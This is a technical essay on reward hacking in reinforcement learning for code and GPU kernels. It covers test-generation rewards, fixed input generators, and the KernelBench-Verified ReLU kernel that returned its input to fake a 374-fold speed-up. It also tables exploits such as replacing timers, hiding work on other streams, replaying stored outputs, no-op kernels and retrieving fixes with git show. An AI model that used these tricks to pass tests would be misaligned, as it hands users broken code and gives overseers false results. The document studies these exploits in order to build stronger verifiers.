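$$r = 0.85\,\frac{\text{programs caught}}{\text{programs sampled}} + 0.15\,\frac{\text{valid tests}}{\max(\text{tests written},\, 12)}$$

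A test is valid if the reference solution passes it within ten seconds. The system discards invalid tests before it counts which programs the suite catches, so a test that has a wrong expected answer or is impossible to pass catches no programs and lowers the second term of the reward.

If the four sampled programs were the two guarded programs, the table program and the general program, the three visible tests would catch none of them and earn about 0.04. A suite with only p(3) = 5 would catch three of the four and earn 0.65. A suite with only p(3) = 6 would earn 0.

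The 12 in the denominator prevents the test writer from collecting the full validity reward with a few safe tests. When Lee and colleagues removed this floor and divided by the number of tests written, the model ended up writing only two or three trivial tests copied from the examples in the problem statement, the same kind of inputs that the table program memorises. When they left validity out of the reward, more than half of the tests were invalid.

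The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on 15,249 competition problems. On 945 other problems, Lee and colleagues sampled 32 programs from a larger model and chose the one that passed the most generated tests:

| Source of the tests | Accuracy with programs by Qwen3-8B | Accuracy with programs by Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the dataset's tests | 11.7% | 14.0% |
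| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B with UTRL | 14.9% | 17.3% |
| The dataset's own tests | 20.3% | 24.2% |

The small trained model wrote better tests than GPT-4.1, a much more capable general model from 2025, but its tests were still well behind the dataset's own. UTRL's tests also beat CURE's when both methods started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used 4,500 problems, scoring 14.1 per cent against 9.7 per cent with Qwen3-8B's programs. UTRL's solution writer solved 15.3 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 15.9 per cent when trained on the dataset's tests and less than 12 per cent when trained on tests by GPT-4o.

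### The evidence for collusion

None of these experiments measured collusion. Wang, Yan and colleagues give it as a reason for their design, but the single model they compare against had no access to its programs while writing tests. They set it up that way to prevent collusion, so the comparison can't show how often collusion would have happened. A direct experiment would let one model read its own programs, reward those programs with its own tests, and check whether the tests are more lenient than the ones it writes for another model's programs.

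The experiments did produce trivial tests, but in settings where collusion is an unlikely explanation. In Code-A1, setting α to 1 was enough to produce them, even though separate models wrote the code and the tests. In UTRL, tests became trivial because a few easy ones could satisfy the validity reward. Trivial tests are therefore weak evidence of collusion, and using separate models doesn't prevent them. They result from a scheme that rewards valid tests but gives too little reward for catching faults.

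Two models from the same checkpoint can also make the same mistake. If both treat 1 as a prime, having one write the code and the other write the tests won't correct the error, but a reference solution will.

### What the designs still depend on

| System | Who writes programs and tests | What shows that a test is right |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | One model | Programs that pass the ground-truth tests |
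| Code-A1 | Two models | A reference solution |
| UTRL | Two models | A reference solution |
| ZeroCoder | One model | Agreement among the model's own programs and tests |

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses neither kind of outside answer. It runs a model's programs on the model's own tests and selects a consensus set of programs that are probably correct. Programs in the set earn 1 and the others 0. A test earns 1 if a program drawn from the set passes it, plus the share of that program's mutants that fail the test, multiplied by a weight that rises from 1.0 to 1.5. Fan and colleagues added the mutation term because `assert True` would satisfy the first condition.

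The mutation term does not help against a shared error. Suppose the loops that form the consensus all count 1 as a prime. With the same ten mutants as before and a weight of 1.0, the false test p(5) = 7 earns 1.8 and the correct test p(5) = 11 earns 0.8. Training would then reinforce the error in both the code and the tests.

The consensus must be right often enough to be useful. Without any ground truth, ZeroCoder improved Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's code generation by 14.5 per cent relative to the untrained model. Fan and colleagues found that fixed rules for choosing the consensus became less reliable as the model changed during training. Recalibrating the rules with as few as ten labelled problems raised the gain to 21.6 per cent.

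A reference solution settles which answers are correct, but Code-A1 and UTRL also need a solution writer that makes varied mistakes. A test earns nothing for catching a fault that no sampled program has. If the solution writer never produces a table program, the test writer isn't specifically rewarded for learning to expose one. In UTRL's second round, the first term of the reward started at 0.375, down from 0.626, because the improved programs were harder to catch. It recovered to 0.447, and a third round brought no notable further gain. Mutants provide a fixed set of faults that doesn't shrink as the solution writer improves, though these faults are less like the mistakes a model makes.

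CURE also needs variety, since a group without a correct program can't show that a test is right. *EvolveCoder* (2026), which improves test suites before training, explicitly requires each new test to pass on at least one sampled program and fail on at least one other. It also discards tests that fewer than a tenth of the programs pass, as probably wrong. If only one program in a group of 16 is general and the rest fail on *n* = 3, this filter would discard the correct test p(3) = 5.

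The CURE, Code-A1 and UTRL papers don't report how often their trained solution writers special-case inputs. The writers' programs became more accurate, which is good evidence that the generated tests are useful, but this doesn't show whether the remaining failures are ordinary mistakes or the result of special-casing.

### Agents graded on their own tests

Some recent work on coding agents grades the tests they write, as Mohsin and colleagues did in training. *SWE Atlas* (2026) is a benchmark and doesn't train agents. It runs an agent's tests on deliberately broken code and uses a rubric to check that they cover what the task asked for. More capable models wrote fewer, more precise tests. An agent can't score well by asserting its own program's outputs, because the benchmark supplies both the faults and the rubric.

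In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extended software over several stages. The agent's last test run passed in 73.8 per cent of the stages, but only 52.7 per cent of those stages passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4 per cent for all stages. If agents had been rewarded for a passing final run, almost half of the rewards would have gone to work that failed the hidden tests, even before training gave the agents any reason to write easier tests.

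How well an agent's own check predicts the hidden test results depends somewhat on which tests it runs. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B at the point when the agent's own check first passed. If the agent had run the file or module that contained the hidden tests, its patch passed them 72 per cent of the time. The figure was 60 per cent if it had run only its own script, but this is based on about 45 runs. It was also 60 per cent if the agent had run other tests from the repository, so tests by human developers were no more reliable than the agent's script when they covered the wrong part of the code.

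*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports 184 cases in which an agent's last test run passed and the agent claimed success, but the grader rejected the work. The agent had run the repository's own suite in 93 of these cases, and its own script or a selection of tests in the other 91.

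## Code that is correct only on the inputs the tests generate

A model can pass a fixed list of tests by storing the answers. Designers can prevent this by generating fresh inputs for every test run and using a reference solution to compute the answers. The guarded and table programs then fail almost immediately. But a program still only has to be right on the inputs the generator produces, and the easiest such program to write may be wrong on others.

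Suppose the generator for the prime task draws *n* evenly from 1 to 30. This program passes every test:

```python
def p(n):
    c = 1
    while n > 0:
        c += 1
        if all(c == d or c % d != 0 for d in (2, 3, 5, 7)):
            n -= 1
    return c
```

It works like the general program but tries only four divisors. Those are enough for numbers below 121, so it returns the first 30 primes correctly, up to 113. For *n* = 31 it returns 121, which is 11 × 11, instead of 127, and every later answer is also wrong. The program has no guards and no stored answers. It does less work than the general program, so a reward for speed would favour it.

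### How many random tests are enough

Let *e* be the share of generated inputs on which a program is wrong, and *u* the share of inputs in real use on which it is wrong. Tests measure *e*, although users care about *u*. For the four-divisor program, *e* is 0, but *u* is 97 per cent if users ask for each of the first 1,000 primes equally often. The rates can differ because the generator never produces some inputs that occur in real use, or because it produces inputs in different proportions.

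If a program faces *k* independent tests, the probability that all of them miss the fault is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1 - e)^k$$

| Share of generated inputs that fail | 5 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write faster programs for graphics processors. It checked each program on 1,000 random inputs (the last column of the table) because it found the 5 used in earlier work (the first column) insufficient. Using more inputs makes rare failures much more likely to be caught, but it can't reveal failures on inputs that the generator never produces. For the four-divisor program, raising the upper limit of the range from 30 to 31 helps more than any number of extra tests. One input in 31 then fails, and 100 tests miss the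 fault only 4 per cent of the time.

Repeated testing during training helps if the inputs change each round. With 100 fresh inputs per round and all-or-nothing scoring, a program that fails on 1 input in 1,000 earns an average reward of 0.90, against 1 for a correct program. The difference is small, but over many rounds it favors the correct program. When *e*, the share of generated inputs on which the flawed program fails, is 0, both programs always earn 1 and the update does not favor the correct one.

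### A kernel that returned its input

A real case comes from KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks in which a model rewrites operations from the PyTorch library as faster programs for graphics processors, called kernels. One task is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The test input is a tensor, here a table of numbers, with 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, all drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, describe what OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for it. In simplified form:

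```python
def relu(x):
    if x.shape == (4096, 393216):
        return x
    return correct_relu(x)
```

One kernel returned its input unchanged, which is the right answer when none of the numbers are negative. Because this takes almost no time, the benchmark reported a 374-fold speed-up. A single test checked about 1.6 billion random numbers, none of which could expose the fault. The kernel failed when Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of the inputs.

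Here the fallback is sound and the fast path is wrong, which reverses the guarded prime program. The two need different tests:

| Program | Where it is wrong | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded prime program | Fallback | Any input that matches no guard |
| ReLU kernel | Fast path | The same shape with negative values |
| Four-divisor program | Everything past *n* = 30 | A larger *n* |

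Inspecting the fallback, as the first section advises, would therefore not reveal the fault in the ReLU kernel. Testing a different shape would also miss it, because the kernel then runs its correct code. A generator that chose the number of rows and columns at random up to these sizes would hit the guarded shape about once in 1.6 billion draws, and adding negative values to the other shapes would not help.

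Coverage would not help either, because one test with the original shape and one with another shape together execute both branches. After that, nothing directs a fuzzer that looks for unexecuted code to keep trying values behind the guard.

A test suite can catch such a kernel by changing the input distribution while keeping the shape the same, as Zhang and colleagues' own suite does. They argue that earlier suites cannot catch it because those suites vary shapes or distributions, but this holds only for suites that change the shape.

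### The four input distributions

KernelBench-Verified keeps every shape fixed and runs each kernel on four versions of the inputs:

| Inputs | Faults they target |
|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary errors |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow and errors that build up with large values |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Underflow and division by values near zero |
| Multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts that assume positive inputs |

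A kernel that fails on any version counts as incorrect, however fast it is. Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes fixed because fast kernels legitimately depend on them. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop that runs exactly 64 times, which lets the compiler unroll it. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch and is correct for the size the task specifies.

They tested seven models, with five attempts per problem. On 35 of the 250 problems (14 per cent), at least one model wrote a kernel that passed the standard test and failed one of the new versions. Of these 35 problems, 26 were among the 100 with a single operation, where shortcuts are simplest, 7 were among the 100 with chains of operations, and 2 were among the 50 full neural networks. Reversing the sign caught the most failures.

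The 14 per cent includes every problem on which any of the seven models failed, and some failures were honest numerical mistakes, so it is not a rate of cheating. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which loses accuracy when the two terms are close. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

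The new tests had a moderate effect on measured speed, reducing GPT-5.5's average speed-up on the single-operation problems from 1.37 to 1.17. The ReLU kernel alone could explain more than a third of that drop, because the average is a geometric mean and one 374-fold speed-up among about a hundred results raises it by 6 per cent. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 to 0.88, but most of that drop came from timing the kernels against a faster configuration of PyTorch.

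#### What still got through

After these corrections, 453 kernels still appeared faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two language models judge each one, then reviewed the six that both flagged. They classed two as legitimate uses of a fixed size and four as hacks.

The four are a mixed group. One kernel uses the wrong element of a vector to calculate a loss function, but the result is an average over about a billion terms, so the error falls below the tolerance. Another computes running products along a row, and when the product reaches exactly 0, it fills the rest of the row with zeros and stops. It is hard to see why this is a hack, because once a running product is 0, it stays 0 for any finite inputs.

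But the count leaves out eight kernels that only one judge flagged. According to the paper, these contain incorrect algebraic simplifications whose results happen to stay within the tolerance. So probably more than four wrong kernels passed, though still a small share of the 453.

The standard prompt includes the code that creates the test inputs, so GPT-5.5 had access to their shape and range of values. For the four flagged problems, Zhang and colleagues removed this code and described the inputs only in general terms. The regenerated kernels no longer contained the shortcuts. This precaution is easy to take, but four problems are too few to show how well it works. Hiding the exact sizes also rules out legitimate optimisations like the 64-step loop.

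### When the tolerance hides a wrong answer

Kernels add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the results differ slightly, so tests accept any output within a set tolerance of the reference. The tolerance can let a wrong program pass even when every test input would expose it in exact arithmetic. Suppose the task is to average a billion random numbers between 0 and 1, with a tolerance of 0.001. The average almost always lies within about 0.00003 of 0.5, so a program that ignores its input and returns 0.5 passes any number of tests.

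Li and colleagues found an exploit of this kind while using GRPO to train a model with a reward for speed. Some of the model's programs stored a result under the memory address of the input. When a later input had the same address, the program returned the stored result instead of calculating a new one. The random inputs should have exposed this, but in a few cases the stored output was close enough to the correct one to pass.

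Adding test inputs with clearly different answers would fix this. If the numbers to be averaged are three times as large, the correct answer is 1.5, and both 0.5 and a result stored from an earlier test are far outside the tolerance. More inputs from the same distribution would not reliably catch either program, because the correct answers would usually still be close to 0.5.

Most of the exploits in *CUDA-L1* did not depend on the choice of inputs. In the initial training, 82 of 250 programs started work on a parallel stream, a queue of operations that the timer did not measure, which produced an apparent 18-fold speed-up overall. The outputs could still be entirely correct. Li and colleagues fixed this by making the timer wait for all streams, and reported that instructions in the prompt were not enough.

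They also added a model that uses a database of known exploits to inspect any program with a sudden jump in reward. To keep any single program from dominating, they clipped normalised rewards at 1.5. GRPO can undo the clipping when it rescales rewards within each group, just as it can magnify a small bonus. The paper does not test how much each measure contributed.

Another training system, *Dr. Kernel* (2026), can check kernels on several random inputs, but its model wrote code that used PyTorch's training-mode flag to decide when to skip its own kernel. The system now rejects a program that runs no custom kernel in either mode. Random inputs also can't catch a broken kernel that falls back on the reference implementation, because the outputs are correct. *Kevin* (2025) reports this exploit from training.

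### Exploits by agents that were not in training

*CUDA-L1* and *Dr. Kernel* show that a reward can reinforce these exploits. KernelBench-Verified tests finished models, so it shows that they can write such code but not which reward, if any, taught them to. The same is true of the most detailed count of exploits, by Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*. Their agents tried to speed up 235 operations taken from recent AI models, and automatic checks and a model judge flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent:

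| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work on another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a stored output | 67 | 1.6% |
| Others | 29 | 0.7% |

None of the named categories covers programs that, like the ReLU kernel, are correct only for the generator's range of values. Perhaps the agents rarely wrote one, since each problem came with about 16 different sizes and several rounds of random inputs. But the table would not include a program that passed the tests and did not look suspicious to the judge, so the missing category is only weak evidence that such programs were rare.

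Unlike the programs in *CUDA-L1*, the agents' programs stored a correct result calculated during the correctness check and replayed it during the timing runs. Better test inputs don't prevent this if nobody checks the outputs of the timing runs. Lin and colleagues copy the inputs to a slightly different memory address for each timing run, so that a program cannot recognise them by address.

### Choosing better inputs

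Extra draws don't reach the missing inputs, so the generator has to change. The most direct way is to include boundary cases and inputs designed to break plausible programs. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) asks a language model for ten small input generators per problem, each aimed at an edge case, and adds one further difficult input. It gets the expected outputs from a slow but simple solution. None of these inputs is random. The tests accepted wrong programs half as often as tests from AceCoder, an earlier method that asks a model for 20 complete tests. This result supports designing inputs over simply asking for tests, but the comparison didn't include random inputs.

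Designed inputs must also be valid, or they will penalise correct programs. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competition problems, uses a formal verifier to prove that each generator can produce only valid inputs. Its generators have a random mode and adversarial modes for smallest and largest sizes, boundary values and many duplicates. If the task also says how to handle invalid inputs, such a generator would never test that handling. The C compiler that accepted invalid programs had passed a suite that also left this untested.

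In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wanted to reward programs for speed during training, but the original tests in a collection of competition problems used such small inputs that fast and slow solutions took almost the same time. At most 3.8 per cent of the problems had tests that separated human solutions well by running time. With larger inputs from model-written generators, the share rose to 48.2 per cent.

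In one comparison, the share of programs that were both correct and fast was 43.5 per cent lower, in relative terms, after training on problems whose tests did not separate solutions well. The problems also differed, so the tests may not explain the whole gap.

Chambon and colleagues also added 430,215 correctness tests and required programs to pass them regardless of speed. For each problem, a model wrote ten generators that each supplied 15 candidate inputs, and the researchers kept only the inputs on which human solutions gave the same answer. This filter removes many invalid tests, but it may also remove unusual inputs that many people got wrong, which are the ones most worth keeping.

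#### Properties instead of answers

When there is no reference solution, property-based testing can check stated properties of the output instead, but it still depends on the input generator. For the prime task, a test might check that the result is a prime number, which a program that always returns 2 would pass. A stronger test checks that p(1) is 2 and that p(*n* + 1) is the next prime after p(*n*). Although these properties define the function completely, the four-divisor program still passes if the generator produces only small values of *n*. Similarly, a test for ReLU might check that the output is never negative, and a program that returns its input unchanged passes if all the generated inputs are positive.

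Weak properties are especially risky when software derives them automatically. In *Option-GRPO*, Kadam (2026) trains a model to use unfamiliar programming libraries, with rewards from running the code and from properties based on the libraries' type signatures (the kinds of value each function takes and returns). The prime function takes and returns a whole number, so a function that always returns 0 matches its signature. Kadam's model solved 61.4 per cent of tasks at the first attempt, against 52.7 per cent with ordinary GRPO. The comparison tests a way of building programs from reusable steps, so it doesn't show whether rewards based on properties encourage code that satisfies only the signature.

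#### Generators that change during training

A model can tailor its code to any fixed generator. Even the four distributions in KernelBench-Verified are predictable, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that learned which one it had failed could adjust its code to that distribution alone. One alternative is to train the generator as well. *ATGen* (2025) does this by pitting it against increasingly difficult wrong programs, then uses the generator's tests to reward a solution writer. The solution writer's reward kept rising with these tests but levelled off with tests from an older generator, UTGen. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because each reward was measured on its own generator's tests, and easier tests would also produce higher rewards.

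Zhang and colleagues suggest having a language model read each kernel and write inputs that target its likely weaknesses. This seems the most promising remedy for the ReLU kernel. A model that sees the guard can tell which shape to keep and which values to change, while random search over shapes would almost never find that shape. Code-A1's test writer already reads programs this way, and it lost its advantage when it could not read them. The method requires an extra model call for each program, and the model can still miss an assumption less obvious than a comparison with two exact sizes.

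Designers can look for gaps in the verifier before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the verifier (searching for wrong outputs that it accepts) and comparing its decisions with those of a stricter version. In controlled experiments, simple search and small-scale reinforcement learning both exploited such errors to earn high rewards for incorrect answers. These were not full training runs of language models, but the check takes few resources. For KernelBench, designers could submit programs that return their input, a constant or the previous result.

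Zhang and colleagues ran a related check on the reference solutions and found three problems whose correct output is zero for every input. GPT-5.5 exploited this by returning zeros, which gave speed-ups of 34 to 235 times. Because zero is always correct for these problems, no choice of inputs could have exposed the shortcut, so Zhang and colleagues removed them.

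## Does the pressure move to other exploits? The argument and its premises

Every remedy described so far leaves some wrong programs with a full reward. Coverage penalises guards but not tables, and hidden tests catch both but miss a program that is right only on the generator's inputs. This pattern suggests an argument against adding measures to the reward:

1. Every added measure accepts some bad programs.
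2. The model can write those programs.
3. They cost the model less to find than honest solutions do.
4. Training reinforces whatever scores highest.
5. Added measures therefore move the gaming elsewhere instead of reducing it.

The conclusion is about the amount of gaming, and it holds only if new exploits fully replace the old ones. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's programs are lookup tables. After a change to the reward, only 10 per cent are, but another 20 per cent use a new exploit. The new exploit offsets two thirds of the drop in lookup tables, yet gaming has still fallen from 40 to 30 per cent. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that some exploit still works, not how common it becomes.

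### The total rewards of the example programs

In the running example, adding measures can produce either outcome. The middle column of the table weights the visible pass rate at 0.5 and line coverage and mutation score at 0.25 each. The last column halves those weights and gives the hidden pass rate a weight of 0.5.

| Program | Without hidden tests | With hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.00 | 0.50 |
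| Guarded, with the last answer as fallback | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| General | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Guarded | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Guards in front of a faulty loop | 0.74 | 0.37 |

In the earlier group of two guarded programs, one table program and one general program, all four tie when the reward includes only the visible tests. Adding coverage and mutation score gives the table program an advantage of +1.71, the general program −0.28 and each guarded program −0.71. Training then moves the model from guards to tables, which is displacement, and also discourages the correct solution. Once the reward includes the hidden tests, the general program gets +1.73, the table program −0.48 and each guarded program −0.62.

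Only the hidden tests put the general program ahead of the table program here. If the reward consisted only of visible and hidden tests, weighted equally, the general program would lead by 0.5. Adding coverage and mutation score reduces that lead to 0.475, because two equivalent mutants lower the general program's mutation score. If the tool discarded those mutants, coverage and mutation score would favour neither program.

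### Every added measure accepts some bad programs

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) supports this premise with counts. It defines an exploit as a patch that passes a task's tests but behaves differently from the reference patch. Single-attempt attacks by language models found exploitable tasks in three collections: 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. More attempts might find more exploitable tasks. Such counts need checking, because in 28 of 91 supposed exploits an attacking model had reproduced the reference patch without having seen it.

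The premise is not true of every task. A function that returns the number of days in a month, given the month and whether the year is a leap year, has only 24 possible inputs, so a hidden suite can test them all. But few programming tasks are that small, and for the rest a formal result makes the premise look almost impossible to deny.

### A theorem about imperfect rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy, which is what training uses. A policy π is the model's full set of probabilities for what to write in each situation, and *J*(π) is the average reward it earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

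$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

so that an improvement on the proxy can make the true result worse.

Let the true reward be 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise, and let the proxy be the reward with hidden tests, as given in the table above. A model that always writes the table program averages 0.50 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. Another model writes the general program 40 per cent of the time and otherwise writes code that doesn't compile and scores 0. It averages 0.39 on the proxy and 0.40 on the true reward. The first model therefore has the higher average proxy reward, even though the proxy scores the general program above every wrong one.

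Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy avoids such reversals only if it gives all policies the same average score or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. The proof assumes that the set of possible policies contains an open set, roughly a policy together with every small change to its probabilities.

The proof is short for models that can choose at random between whole behaviours. If two rewards are unhackable, some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. Mixing the two policies in different proportions produces every average reward in between, so any other policy matches one mixture on the true reward and one on the proxy. If those mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other. In the example, always writing the table program matches a mixture with no general programs on the true reward and one with 51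 per cent on the proxy. The mixture with 40 per cent lies between these, so it beats the table program on the true reward and loses to it on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues showed that finite sets of policies allow proxies that are not hackable, trivial or equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, not all lie on one line. The correction matters even with two policies, because if the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy that distinguishes them can only agree with that ranking or reverse it.

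The theorem also assumes finitely many situations and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A code-writing model fits if a situation means all the text so far and programs have a maximum length. The assumption that the set of policies contains an open subset is more doubtful, because a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so training can reach only a thin slice of all policies. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets without an open subset allow unhackable proxies and others don't.

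The main limitation for the displacement argument is that hackability is a yes-or-no property. The example's reward is hackable both with and without hidden tests, yet the two versions score the table program very differently. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

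*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to the practical question, under which reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves a model with a lower true reward than the base model had. A model that special-cases some tasks but solves more overall than the base model would not count as hacking, though its special cases could still mislead a user.

### The model can write the bad programs

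Special-casing visible tests takes little skill, and when the environment already contains an answer, the model only has to find it. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that used the `git show` command to retrieve the fix for a bug in Django, a web framework. In another environment it copied the required code from a build directory, and in a third it recovered it from a parallel source directory.

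To game hidden tests, the model needs a program that is right on most of the inputs the generator produces and wrong elsewhere. The ReLU kernel was such a program, but there the model could read how the benchmark generated the inputs.

A model that can write the exploit must also do so during training. Suppose it does so once in 10,000 attempts. A run with 16 programs for each of 1,000 tasks would then contain one or two examples on average, with a 20 per cent chance of none. But if the earlier fine-tuning data contains a few examples of cheating, the exploit can become far more common, as in Countdown-Code, so rarity then offers little protection.

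### Exploits cost less to find than honest solutions

*Kevin*, which trained a model to write GPU kernels, provides the best support for this premise. Its score for a correct kernel is

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{\text{running time of PyTorch}}{\text{running time of the kernel}}$$

and an incorrect kernel earns 0. A program that just calls the PyTorch operation it should replace is correct and runs at PyTorch's speed, so it scores 1.3. An honest kernel that takes twice as long scores 0.8. Unless the evaluation rejects the copy, honest work pays better only when it beats PyTorch.

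In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, copying was frequent. Kevin's developers explain that when a model can't write correct kernels, the exploits are likely to be the only programs with a positive reward, and GRPO's normalisation then amplifies them. In a group of 16 with one exploit and 15 failures, the exploit gets an advantage of +3.87, whatever the size of its reward. If four honest kernels get the same reward as the exploit, all five get an advantage of +1.48.

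The premise therefore depends on the model and the task. Kevin's developers switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model that wrote enough correct kernels for training to reinforce. SpecBench generally found smaller gaps for more capable models, which also suggests that gaming becomes less attractive as honest solutions become easier.

An added measure can also make it harder for honest solutions to earn reward. In *Auditing Reward Hackability*, language models wrote extra tests to block exploits, but 61.9 per cent of these tests failed on the reference patch. If designers add such a test without running it on a known-correct solution, a correct program may get no reward, and the exploit may be the only behaviour left to reinforce. A model might respond by hardcoding, as agents sometimes did when given faulty tests in EvilGenie.

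### Training reinforces whatever scores highest

This premise is right about the direction of the update, but GRPO compares only the programs that the model writes. An exploit that never appears in a group is not reinforced, and one that earns the same reward as an honest solution is not favored over it.

In a simplified form of training, each round multiplies the probability of every fully rewarded program by the same factor. The ratio of exploits to honest solutions stays constant while failures disappear, so the starting ratio determines their final shares. The following shares are invented, and the remaining programs fail every test. The subtler exploit passes both visible and hidden tests.

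| | Capable model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions at the start | 4% | 0.1% |
| Table programs at the start | 8% | 8% |
| Subtler exploits at the start | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Exploits after training on visible tests | 68% | 99% |
| Exploits after training on visible and hidden tests | 11% | 83% |

The same hidden tests remove most of the capable model's gaming but mostly change the form of the weak model's. At the start, they cut the share of all programs that earn a reward by gaming from 8.5 to 0.5 per cent in both models. The models differ in the share of exploits among rewarded programs, which is the share that training spreads. Khalifa and colleagues similarly measure hacking as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests, reasoning that a program that fails those tests has neither solved the task nor exploited the reward.

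The calculation assumes that exploits and honest solutions earn the same reward. If an exploit earns more, it can become dominant even if it is rare at first. For example, if the reward included speed, the faulty ReLU kernel would have a large advantage over an honest one.

### Fooling every measure at once

The argument for adding measures is that an exploit must get past all of them, and fewer programs can. If three independent measures each accept a tenth of bad programs, only one bad program in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three accept the same tenth, the second and third measures reject no bad programs that the first accepts.

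Visible pass rate, coverage and mutation score are close to that second case when the tools run the visible tests on the solution writer's own program. All three depend only on how the program behaves on the visible inputs, and the table program gets a full score on each. The hidden tests use different inputs, so they miss different exploits. But another hidden suite from the same input generator would not catch the four-divisor program, which passes any number of tests with *n* up to 30.

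The measures must also act together. In the weighted sum above, the table program still scores 0.50 despite failing every hidden test. It would score zero under a strict conjunction, which rewards a program only if it passes every check.

But requiring a program to pass every check works only if legitimate programs pass them all. Suppose the designers demand a mutation score of 100 per cent and don't remove equivalent mutants. The table program then passes, while the general program fails because it scores only 80 per cent.

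So adding a measure reduces gaming under three conditions: the new measure rejects programs that the others accept, a high score on one measure can't offset a failure on another, and the model already writes correct programs often enough that they turn up during training. All three may hold for a capable model trained with a good hidden suite, but none holds for a weak model when coverage is added to its visible tests.

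### Kevin's exploits and rules

Displacement also predicts that a new exploit will become common after developers block an earlier one. A list of several exploits is not enough to show this, because the model may have used all of them from the start.

Kevin's developers gave a reward of 0 to code that contained the telltale sign of each exploit:

| Exploit | Rule |
|---|---|
| Calling the PyTorch operation instead of writing a kernel | No `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional` |
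| Wrapping a broken kernel in an error handler that falls back on PyTorch | No `try` or `except` |
| Inheriting the reference implementation unchanged | No `pass` |

The stronger model then used a different shortcut. Some tasks required it to fuse several operations into one kernel, which saves time because intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back. The model fused only simple operations such as ReLU and left the compute-intensive one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. The developers then introduced a stricter check that gave 0 to any response containing PyTorch's functional operators.

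Of the published training runs considered here, this is the closest case to displacement, but it is weak evidence. The developers had changed the model between the early exploits and the partial fusion, and *Kevin* does not establish which rules were already in force when the new shortcut appeared. It also gives no frequencies, so the total amount of gaming may have fallen. The new shortcut was also milder, because the model wrote a working kernel for part of the task.

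The final results suggest that honest work improved. On 100 tasks kept out of training, with eight rounds of revision allowed per attempt, the average share of attempts that produced a correct kernel rose from 11 per cent for QwQ-32B to 46 per cent for Kevin. The average speed relative to PyTorch, counting incorrect attempts as zero, rose from 0.08 to 0.40. These figures may include some undetected exploits, but Kevin could not have used the three early methods to reach them.

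More direct evidence about added measures comes from a failed experiment in which Kevin's developers also rewarded kernels for intermediate steps, such as compiling or running. The model then concentrated on those steps and wrote kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct. Like coverage, compiling is a property that a wrong program can have, so rewarding it gave the model a new way to earn reward without solving the task.

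### Six exploits from fine-tuning GPT-5

In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) trained a much stronger model on similar tasks and identified six exploits. One of their defences is a reachability check, which follows the names in the code from the program's starting point to see whether the program refers to a custom kernel. The last column follows from how that check works.

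| Exploit | What the program does | Passes the reachability check? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the standard operation | No |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | No |
| Ghost optimisation | Calls the kernel only in a branch that never runs | Yes |
| Identity kernel | Calls the standard operation, then a kernel that copies the result | Yes |
| No-op kernel | Adds zeros or multiplies by ones | Yes |
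| Unused output | Runs a kernel and discards its result | Yes |

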